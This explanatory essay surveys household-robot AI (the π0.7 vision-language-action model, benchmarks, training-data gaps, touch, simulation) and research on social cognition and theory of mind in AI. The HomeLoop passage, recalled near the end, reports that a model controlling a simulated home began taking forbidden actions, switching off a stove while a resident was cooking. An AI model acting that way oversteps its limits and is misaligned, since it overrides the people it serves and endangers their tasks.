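
Most robots in recent household tests use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. π0.7 is a good example because Ai and colleagues describe its design in detail.

Developers start with a network already trained on pictures and text from the internet. For π0.7 they used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with about 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model can therefore recognise a fridge before it has controlled a robot arm.

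Next they train it on recordings of robots. Each recording contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, the commands that moved it, and a description of the task. The model sees what the robot sensed up to a certain moment and has to predict the commands that came next. Training adjusts the parameters to make this average as large as possible:

average of log π(a | o, C)

Here o is what the robot has recently sensed, C is the instruction and any other context, a is the movement in the recording, and π(a | o, C) is the probability the model gives to that movement.

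A smaller network, with 860 million parameters, produces the movement itself. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five steps into 50 commands, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands while the model prepares the next set from newer pictures, so it can correct its course two or three times a second.

A model trained this way will copy clumsy demonstrations as faithfully as good ones. Ai and colleagues dealt with this by labelling each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. They tested the labels by training models with and without them on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry recordings. Adding worse recordings sometimes lowered performance without labels but kept improving it with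 them, so better software had made the same data more useful.

For longer jobs, another network breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps like "open the fridge door". An image generator can also produce a picture of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, which conveys details that are hard to put into words.

All this takes far more computing than a bee's brain seems to use. π0.7 runs on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s, tens of thousands of times the central estimate for a bee. The chip takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to produce a set of commands. Drawing a set of goal pictures takes four H100s another 1.25 seconds, so the robot keeps moving while it waits. Robots that use such models are a fair test of the insect argument, because poor performance could not be explained by a lack of computing power while they run.

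### Tests in unfamiliar homes

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In each of 14 scenarios, it had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying things away or cleaning up a spill. It followed a large share of the instructions and clearly beat the company's earlier models. But the score is per instruction, and a robot that follows each instruction 80% of the time will get through five in a row only about a third of the time.

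Across all experiments, π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks it had trained on. It succeeded 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot.

In their most impressive result, the shirt-folding test, π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts with the heavy arms. Ten expert operators, who had also learned on the lighter robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. People usually tilted the lighter robot's gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 didn't copy this movement with the heavy arms. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited those arms better.

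The comparison favours the model, because the people were controlling an awkward machine and had not practised. A robot that matches them would probably still fold shirts less well than a person using their own hands. The people also made only 30 attempts, so their true success rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower.

π0.7 could not do long, unfamiliar jobs simply by being asked. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person had to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues then used these coaching sessions to train a second network to give the instructions. With its help, the robot did five new tasks alone about as well as it had with a human coach. This is a cheap way to teach a robot, but people still worked out the plan.

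It is also hard to know how new the tasks were. The training data is so varied that Ai and colleagues can't rule out that it contained something similar, and they had videos of people using similar appliances. They reply that this kind of generalisation consists of recombining familiar skills. That is reasonable, but success rates may be much lower on tasks less like anything in the data.

Companies choose their own tests, so shared benchmarks are a useful check. RoboCasa365 has 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, and its standard test uses 50 of those tasks. According to the *Auriga Technical Report* (2026), 18 need a single skill, 16 are longer tasks of a kind the robot has seen in demonstrations, and 16 are longer tasks of an unfamiliar kind. In July 2026, *CheckVLA* (2026) reported the best average score among the systems it compared, 36.1%. An older Physical Intelligence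 model, π0.5, averaged 16.9%.

The benchmark's maintainer has also re-tested one system independently, with 30 attempts at each task. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026) lists the results, including these:

| Task | Kind | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Move an object from the sink to the counter | Single skill | 97% |
| Open a drawer | Single skill | 73% |
| Move around the kitchen | Single skill | 27% |
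| Turn off the stove | Single skill | 13% |
| Load the dishwasher | Several steps | 23% |
| Get toasted bread | Several steps | 0% |

The robot could move an object almost perfectly but usually failed to turn off a stove, so an average across tasks hides large differences. These differences also make it hard to say that a robot has reached a certain "level".

Scores are rising quickly. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compared several systems on 20 of the longer tasks, all requiring the robot to move around. π0.5 succeeded 4% of the time, a newer model from Xiaomi 45%, and the paper's own system, which puts an AI agent in charge of a VLA, 49%. Only the simulated scenes and objects were new, not the tasks. On two tasks with a real robot, the paper's system succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 5 of 20 for an earlier agent-based design.

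Simulated tests can make robots look better than they are. RoboCasa365 gives a robot's software access to the program that checks for success, including live readings of whether each condition has been met, which it wouldn't have in a real kitchen. In *Look Before You Move* (2026), a system trained in simulation completed 38% of its tasks when the researchers moved it to a real mobile robot without further training.

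Testing a robot in a single home can also overestimate its ability. In *HomeLoop* (2026), the AI model Gemma controlled a simulated robot and household devices in ten additional homes. It passed 73 of 174 tests (42%), compared with the 60% predicted from its results on the same tasks in the main home. It also began taking forbidden actions. In seven of the eight homes where researchers tried one cooking task, it switched off the stove while a resident was using it, which it had never done in the main home.

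Specialised robots do much better. By Goldberg's figures, Ambi's machines have sorted over 100 million packages in 22 machine-years, or about one every seven seconds. They drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Their success rate is above 99%, but in a job where little varies except the packages.

Robots also need human help during training. *UniIntervene* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned five real tasks by trial and error while a person corrected it. Compared with an earlier method, the new one raised average success by 8.6% and cut human interventions by 57%. Test results for finished robots seldom include the number of interventions during training, so a high success rate may depend on many hours of unreported correction.

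### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks robots are far behind chatbots mainly because they have so little training data. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset he knew of in 2025 contained about one year of recordings.

He does not spell out how he turned data into time, but one can get the same answer from ordinary assumptions. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes that a person reads 300 words a minute and that a word is about 1.3 tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Suppose a model trains on 20 trillion tokens:

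20 trillion tokens ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15.4 trillion words
15.4 trillion words ÷ 300 a minute ≈ 51 billion minutes
51 billion minutes ≈ 97,500 years, reading day and night

Another estimate, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, assumes that a robot records ten useful tokens a second. At that rate, it would need about 6,300 years of nonstop work to collect 2 trillion tokens, and perhaps ten times longer in realistic conditions. This gap is much smaller than in the other estimate mainly because the target is a tenth as large. The assumed rates are similar, since a person reading 300 words a minute gets through 6.5 tokens a second.

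Robot datasets have grown quickly since Goldberg wrote. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, and IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the company Scale AI collected as much in one year. A total of 100,000 hours is about 11.4 years, which cuts the gap from 100,000-fold to about 9,000-fold.

Sergey Levine, a roboticist at Physical Intelligence, thinks the gap is much smaller. Wing VC's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* quotes his estimate that his company's robot data is smaller than the datasets used to train models on both text and images by "between one and two orders of magnitude", or a factor of 10 to 100. He and Goldberg are counting different things, so their figures don't directly contradict each other.

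These figures don't measure how much data a robot needs. A second of video in which a gripper slowly approaches a cup may teach less than a sentence, so robots could need more than 100,000 years of recordings. Goldberg suspects that they need more data than language models do. But a VLA already learns a lot from text and pictures, so it might need far less robot data.

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by the age of eighteen, roughly as many hours as Xiaomi's dataset contains. If robots learned as efficiently as people do, they might already have enough data. *The sample efficiency black hole* makes a similar point about language. By adulthood, a person has heard or read about 200 million tokens, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions. On this view, the underlying shortage is of good learning algorithms, and collecting more data is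 a way to make up for it.

This is partly unfair to robots, because evolution prepared people to learn from their experience. Marshall and Barron make the same point about bees. The parts of a bee's brain have specialised structures, such as a circuit that uses the pattern of polarised light in the sky to determine which way the bee is facing, so a bee doesn't have to learn from examples that the sky is useful for navigation. Marshall and Barron want engineers to copy more of this structure instead of relying on ever larger datasets. Marshall also works for Opteran, which sells robot software based on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

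Variety matters too. Ambi's 22 years of recordings are nearly twice as long as Xiaomi's, but they are mostly of one job, and even 100,000 years of package sorting would not produce a robot that can cook. Ai and colleagues tested the effect of variety by removing a fifth of π0.7's training data. The model became much worse at simple new tasks when they removed the recordings with the most varied tasks, and did significantly better when they removed a random fifth instead.

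### Why video may not be enough

Goldberg estimates that YouTube has about 35,000 years of video. Much of it shows people using their hands, and some companies hope that humanoid robots can learn from film of people at work. Goldberg doubts this because a flat picture doesn't show exactly how fingers move in three dimensions. Brooks makes the deeper objection that video doesn't record touch or force.

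His best evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory, which studies human touch. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled several attempts to pick up a match and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger, and robot hands have nothing close to that.

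Brooks also doubts that the success of AI with speech, images and text will carry over to touch. In those fields, engineers had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit what people see, hear and write. Telephone engineers, for example, learned which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Learning programs could then start from signals known to contain the right information. Nobody has a comparable way to record what a hand feels and play it back.

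The match experiment supports him less than it first seems to. The woman could still light the match with numb fingertips, though more slowly, so feeling in her fingertips wasn't essential. But she had learned to handle matches with normal fingers and could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, so the experiment can't show whether anyone could learn the skill without touch.

π0.7 is also awkward for the strongest version of Brooks's claim. It works from camera images and joint positions, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. Yet it can peel vegetables, slice a courgette and make espresso. Joint positions may give it some indirect information about force, since an arm that pushes against something stops short of where it was told to go. Brooks accepts that robots can fold towels and T-shirts without a sense of touch, because a centimetre or two rarely matters. His doubts are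 about humanoid hands matching human dexterity, and two-fingered grippers can't settle that.

If Brooks is right, robots would need better sensors and a better way to record what people feel, and neither faster chips nor more of the same video will solve the problem. One group at MIT has made a small start by attaching a robot hand to a glove. The wearer moves the robot hand's fingers and feels some of the forces on them, while sensors record what the hand touches, including information that no camera can collect.

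### Substitutes for experience

Companies also try to save money by training robots on simulations, or on recordings of people using hand-held grippers. In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine argues that such data can supplement real robot experience but can't replace it.

His reasoning is roughly that a robot can use what it learned in simulation only as far as the simulation and the real world seem alike to its model. As models improve, they get better at telling the two apart, so they may learn one way of acting in the simulation and another in the world. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by removing details from the images, but then the model can't use those details when they matter.

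One reader replied that tennis players learn most of their skill from drills, which are also a substitute for the real thing. How much real experience a robot needs after training on substitutes is an open question that also depends on the skill, and Levine's argument doesn't include an estimate. Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, because a tiny error in the simulated friction or surface shape can make a robot drop a glass.

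Levine and Goldberg agree that working robots could supply much of the missing data. Makers of a robot useful enough to sell can use the experience it collects to improve it, which leads more people to buy it. Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this cycle could start very soon, and his median guess for robots that can run a household was 2030. Goldberg was more cautious in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), where he doubted that humanoid robots would perform surgery or work as butlers even within ten years. He wants companies to use traditional engineering to get robots into work sooner, as Ambi does.

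The more optimistic view is that robots will improve steadily as long as developers add data and computing. So far, most of the evidence comes from companies that sell robots or models. In a statement published by Physical Intelligence, a firm that packs online orders reports considerable improvement with each new model from π0 to π0.6, but gives no measurements of how performance rises with data. The laundry experiment is better evidence, because Ai and colleagues changed the amount of data but kept the method the same. However, it covers only four amounts of data and one kind of task, and the method's developers ran it themselves.

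Xiaomi's high score in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* is encouraging because another team reported it. But Xiaomi's model differs from π0.5 in more than the size of its dataset, so the score doesn't show how much the extra data helped. These results don't yet amount to a scaling law like those for language models, which would let a developer predict how much a robot would improve with ten times the data.

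### Learning a game without instructions

Robots have to learn from experience that is slow and expensive to collect, so it is useful to test this kind of learning in software. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to find out what its actions do, what the rules are, and what counts as winning. People can solve all the environments.

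When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on another.

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It shows the model what is on the screen, carries out the action the model chooses, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see, since a model can take in only a limited amount at once. A model might discover on its tenth move that a blue switch opens a door. If it can no longer see that move when it reaches another blue switch, it has to discover the rule again.

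The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed to manage this record. The foundation published both results on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the program around the model, not from a later, better model. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies, but the higher score is also relevant to whether a machine can explore and learn, since a fair test of a bee's learning would let it use its memory.

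These scores are strong evidence against the claim that AI systems can't learn in a setting nobody has explained to them. They also show how quickly an apparent limit can disappear. But a game is easy to restart, and its rules don't change with physical conditions such as a wet surface. The model may also keep what it learns only as long as it has the record of the game, unless something saves it, so a robot that learned about one stove this way might have to start again the next morning.

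### Turning computing into experience

Even if data is the bottleneck for robots, hardware can still matter, because computers can simulate some kinds of experience. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulated robots, each ten times faster than real time. Together the robots would collect 10,000 years of experience every year and close Goldberg's gap in ten years. With ten times the computing, that would take one year.

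Faster chips would hardly help collect data from real robots, because eight hours of remote control produce eight hours of recordings. To collect 100,000 years of recordings this way, a company would need 100,000 robots working eight hours a day for three years, plus people to operate them.

Simulation works well for flying and walking, so the shortage of data for those tasks is partly a shortage of computing hardware. For handling objects, a developer with unlimited computing would still need measurements of how real materials bend, slip and stick.

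Larger models are another way to use computing in place of experience. A bigger network can learn more from the internet before it controls a robot. π0.7's image generator helped it most clearly with jobs such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge, when its robot data only showed food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. But a robot has to react in a fraction of a second. π0.7's training allows for delays of up to 240 milliseconds, so a model ten times larger might be too slow without faster chips. If the developer had to choose a smaller model that had learned less, the hardware limit could look like a failure to generalise.

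Better algorithms could make both data and computing less important. If robots could learn from a ten-thousandth as much experience, Goldberg's 100,000 years would shrink to ten, and Xiaomi's dataset would already be large enough. Researchers would probably need a lot of computing to find an algorithm that efficient, as they did with language models, but they would also need robots to test it on.

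An AI system that works only with software can practise programming by writing code and running it, and a computer can check the result without cameras, grippers or people to pick things up. For human-level AI without a body, a lack of this kind of experience is therefore much closer to a lack of computing hardware. Practice is harder to create for work in which success depends on judgement, or on what other people know and want.

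## Social cognition as a missing ability

People get most of their knowledge from other people, so some researchers think AI will stay below human level until it can learn from people and work with them as a child does. That requires social cognition, the ability to perceive and predict other agents, including what they know and want, and to learn from them.

Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, describe a toddler playing with blocks while his father carries an armful of presents to a closet. The father can't open the door without dropping some presents. He looks at the boy, who runs over and opens it.

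To help, the boy has to follow his father's attention and work out that his father wants to put the presents in the closet but has no free hand. Psychologists call the ability to infer what others want, believe and intend *theory of mind*. The boy also cooperates by fitting his actions to his father's goal. He may have learned to open doors by imitating an adult, or an adult may have taught him by opening one slowly and letting him try.

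An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. Ants cooperate to run a colony, but nobody has shown that an ant infers what other ants believe. Friston, Northoff and colleagues report an argument in *Narrow and general intelligence* (2026) that remotely controlled robots and simple robot swarms don't engage in social cognition, because it requires some freedom to choose goals. This requirement seems too strict for measuring an ability, since a robot that only took orders could still be very good at working out what people meant.

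### Why human intelligence may depend on it

Children learn a first language by talking with people, practical skills by joining in with experts, and reading and mathematics usually from teachers, so each generation can start from what earlier ones discovered. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) argue in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. Their cultural intelligence hypothesis is that people evolved special social skills that appear early in life, and that children use them to acquire most of their other mental advantages over apes.

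The social brain hypothesis, associated with the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, applies to primates in general. An animal in a group has to keep track of its allies and rivals, and of how they get on with one another. A group of n animals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 10 has 45 relationships and a group of 50 has 1,225. If tracking them takes a lot of brainpower, primates in larger groups should have larger brains. Dunbar found that primates whose neocortex (the brain's outer layer) is larger relative to the rest of the brain do tend to live in larger groups.

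Herrmann and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't show which mental skills the extra brain tissue supports. Primates may instead have needed larger brains to find fruit that ripens in different places at different times. In 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social life did. Orangutans are also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they have large brains but spend much of their time alone.

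Some evolutionary psychologists think the cultural hypothesis gets the order wrong. In their view, people evolved unusually flexible reasoning that lets them improvise solutions to new problems, and learning from others adds to this ability.

### Children and apes on the same tests

To test the cultural hypothesis, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have done better at both physical and social tasks. If the cultural hypothesis is right, they should have been ahead mainly on the social ones.

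| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Following a person's gaze | 45% | 22% | 17% |
| Working out what a person was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |
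| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The averages fit the cultural hypothesis well, but much of the social gap comes from one short task. Solving a problem after a demonstration had only three trials but counts for a third of the social score, with communication and theory of mind making up the rest. Without the demonstration task, the children's average falls to about 69% and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49%, so the children are still clearly ahead, but by 20 points instead of 38.

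They were also better at some physical tasks that involved hidden causes, such as using a noise to find a reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that people's special ability may be understanding hidden causes, and that other people's thoughts may be just one kind.

The ages make the result harder to interpret. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so toddlers of two and a half had already caught up with much older animals on the physical tasks. People could have greater general intelligence that takes longer to develop, and a test at that age would miss it.

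People designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species. The apes were also bolder than the children around new people and objects, and an ape's boldness didn't predict its social score.

Dogs are a more serious problem for applying the result to AI. They do worse than chimpanzees at physical tasks but better at social ones, and they live with people all their lives. Yet they don't acquire language or mathematics, so good social skills are not enough. Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times, in *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, that people needed these skills to acquire language and mathematics. That is plausible, but the experiment measured what children could do at one age, not what caused their later abilities.

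### From insect-like robots to Cog

In the 1990s, once Brooks judged his insect-like robots close enough to insects, his group built Cog, a robot with a head, torso and arms. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) explains that the group took people as its model because they are the only systems everyone accepts as intelligent.

Cog's designers built the robot around four ideas: development, social interaction, embodiment and the integration of senses. They expected each idea to make human-like intelligence easier to build, partly by reducing the computing it needed. For example, a robot that develops in stages can reuse what it has already learned. Cog first learned which eye movement would bring an object to the centre of its view, then used that knowledge to learn which arm movement would point at the object.

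Social interaction was supposed to make learning easier because a helpful adult simplifies the problem. A parent may remove distractions, point out the important part of a task, or guide a child's hand so the child feels what success is like. The group built a separate robot head with facial expressions so that a person could see how the robot was responding and make the interaction simpler or more demanding. A human shape also let people treat the robot much as they would another person.

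Using the body and combining the senses also reduced the amount of computing Cog needed. Each joint in its arms had its own rhythm generator, which adjusted to the forces at that joint. The arms could turn a crank or pass a Slinky back and forth without a central program to coordinate them. Cog also used its cameras to learn to locate sounds, since things that make a noise often move.

The robots that Brooks and colleagues built had modest social abilities. They could find a face, look at it and locate the eyes, and one robotic head copied a person's nods and head shakes, which doesn't require understanding that they mean "yes" and "no". The group was still trying to combine such skills into shared attention, in which two agents attend to the same thing and each takes account of the other's attention. Their list of unsolved problems included how a robot could learn to communicate with people.

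Cog doesn't show whether social cognition is the main bottleneck. The group reported what its robots could do but didn't compare them with a similar robot that lacked social training. Cog also had a 1990s computer, a limited body and hand-designed software, and any of these could explain why it never became like a child.

### Growing an AI like a child

In 2023, Stefik and Price still thought that AI should develop in stages. An AI would start with some innate abilities, acquire more by exploring the world, and then learn from people. Eventually it would read critically, form hypotheses and judge which sources to trust.

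Stefik and Price describe two gaps that AIs raised this way had not crossed. The Speaking Gap comes at about the level of a two-year-old, before fluent speech. The Reading Gap separates an AI that has only its own experience from one that can learn skillfully and skeptically from written sources. Language models start with text rather than experience, but they complain that these models don't track where a claim came from or assess whether to trust it.

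The proposal is a position paper, and its evidence is mostly about how children learn. It describes real weaknesses in language models, but their progress since then counts against the idea that AI has to go through a toddler stage. The Speaking Gap is a problem for the approach Stefik and Price prefer, and other developers have avoided it by using text.

### What a false-belief test measures

In the best-known test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks a child where Sally will look for the marble. To answer "the basket", the child has to separate what Sally believes from what is true. Theory of mind usually develops between the ages of three and seven, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and younger children often choose the box.

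Language models soon began to pass such tests. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Michal Kosinski, published in 2024, in which a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories. GPT-4 did about as well on them as six-year-old children. But in 2023 Tomer Ullman had shown that small changes to a story could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one story, a person finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". If the bag is opaque, she will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate, although she could see the popcorn.

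The models are several generations old, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. But Ullman's objection still applies to any test that resembles stories in the training data, because a model could learn that characters in such stories are usually wrong.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested how much of the ability comes from text and model size. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models that anyone can download. A character sees somebody move an object in half the passages and is away in the other half. Each passage ends with an unfinished sentence such as "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "box" and "basket".

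Only 14 of the models responded reliably to what the character knew. The best scored 74.5%, while 613 people, each reading one passage, scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that continued, a model ten times larger than the best one would roughly match people. But the trend is loose, since the largest model in the main sample, with 32 billion parameters, did worse than the best one, which had 13 billion.

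Some of the pattern in people's answers seemed to come from language, since both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "John thinks" than after "John looks". But the word patterns these models had learned couldn't fully explain how strongly people responded to what John had seen.

A wrong answer may also have little to do with beliefs. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that scores rose substantially when a separate tool identified and tracked the events in each story. Some tests may therefore mainly measure whether a model can remember where the objects are.

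### Acting on what others know

A useful assistant has to act on another person's beliefs as well as describe them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested this with a text-based team game. For example, your teammate puts an apple in a bag and leaves the room, and an opponent replaces it with a ball. The game master is about to ask your teammate what is in the bag. A correct answer earns your team one point, but telling your teammate the answer first carries a half-point penalty.

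| | Tell your teammate | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate wrongly believes it is an apple | 0.5 | 0 |
| Teammate already knows it is a ball | 0.5 | 1 |

A player who always speaks up wastes points, so the game rewards knowing when help is unnecessary. Ackerman tested 28 models. When they had to choose immediately, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. The most recent ones reached human level on the tasks about other players' knowledge, but all of them failed when they had to recognise that their own knowledge might be out of date because they had left the room.

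When the models could write out their reasoning first, the best were almost perfect at everything, including recognising what they didn't know. The ten human players came from online groups about AI safety and were probably unusually attentive, so the comparison with people is approximate.

Two further experiments help explain the failures. When Ackerman asked six models a question like the one about Sally, they were right 99.7% of the time. But models that chose immediately took the right action in only 64.3% of the cases that required telling a teammate's true belief from a false one. Their score rose to 97.4% when Ackerman listed what each player knew. The models could follow the rules and describe a false belief, but had trouble keeping track of beliefs in a form they could act on.

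Most real cooperation is more complicated than a single decision in a text game. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts AI agents in a simulated house where each can see different things and send only a few messages. For example, agent A might put a bowl on a table in a room that agent B can't enter. If the goal is for B to know that the bowl is there, the researchers write it as K_B(bowl on table). If a third agent, C, must also know that B knows, the goal becomes K_C(K_B(bowl on table)), and one message to B is no longer enough.

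On the harder half of the tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what other agents knew. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the models can report what a partner knows but can't reliably use that information. In 93% of the sampled failures, the agents coordinated badly, often by withholding information or sending it to the wrong partner.

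The score of zero is partly a result of how the researchers made the tasks. They generated the harder half mostly from examples that leading models had failed, and they counted a task as completed only if a model succeeded in all three attempts. On the easier half, Google's Gemini Flash succeeded in 42.5% of its attempts but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions about beliefs, so it was better at acting than at reporting beliefs. The tasks were possible, because the researchers kept only those that agents could complete when every agent had all the information.

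### Eyes, faces and robots

People also show what they want by where they look and move. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on a game with two characters and two boxes. One character knows which box holds a reward and has to guide or mislead the other through speech, gaze, expression and movement.

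Most of the models couldn't make a character look or move consistently towards a box. When a character did give a clear signal, the other character usually failed to respond. One model's signals improved when the researchers removed its pictures. These were small models, with at most about 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best systems.

A program with a hand-built theory of mind succeeded in every version of the game, which suggests that the missing ability depends at least partly on design. But its designers tested it on the kind of problem they built it for, and Sutton warned against this sort of built-in knowledge about other agents. The program might work well for two boxes but fail to improve with more computing.

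Real robots have begun to use human gaze. *Gaze2Act* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that uses a person's gaze to decide which of several similar objects the person means and where to grasp it. On 16 tasks, it did better than earlier systems at identifying the target and completing the job. However, the system is given a recording of the person's gaze from their own point of view, so the robot doesn't have to infer it by watching their eyes. Following a gaze to a cup also takes much less understanding than the toddler needed at the closet door.

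A household robot will need to understand live people who are tired, change plans or don't say what they mean. None of these experiments measures how well a machine does this, because Ackerman's players are characters in a text and the partners in the simulated house and the box game are other AI systems. The AI that turned off the stove while a resident was cooking may have missed what the person wanted, or it may have followed a bad rule.

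### A separate bottleneck or a product of scale

For systems that work in text, the evidence mostly suggests that larger models and more computing improve social cognition, so it doesn't seem to be a separate bottleneck. Larger models are better at false-belief stories, and newer models are better at acting on other players' knowledge. Some of the models that Ackerman tested went from failing to near-perfect scores when they wrote out their reasoning, which uses more computing at run time. Developers achieved this without raising the systems among people.

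*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites an argument by Melanie Sclar and colleagues that tracking beliefs is inherently symbolic, so larger networks won't do it reliably by themselves. Sclar and colleagues raised a model's scores by giving it an explicit record of what each character believed. Ackerman's results are compatible with a milder version of that argument, since listing the players' knowledge helped so much. But the best models can now write such a record themselves, so tracking beliefs looks more like a way of using extra computing than a missing ability.

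AI agents still coordinate unreliably when each knows something different, and better models or more computing may not fix that soon. Many jobs depend on this kind of coordination, so social cognition could delay human-level AI even if it isn't the main bottleneck. Text contains much of what people say about their beliefs and wants, but much less about the glances and half-finished movements that a household robot has to interpret. Robots seem to lack data on these cues much as they lack touch data.

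Comparing robots with insects gives no extra reason to think that AI lacks social cognition. A solitary wasp survives with almost no help from other wasps. Bumblebees can learn by watching one another, but they don't need to do so to fly stably, navigate or recover from damage. The case for social cognition has to rest on the differences between children and apes, and on the mistakes AI systems make when they work with others.
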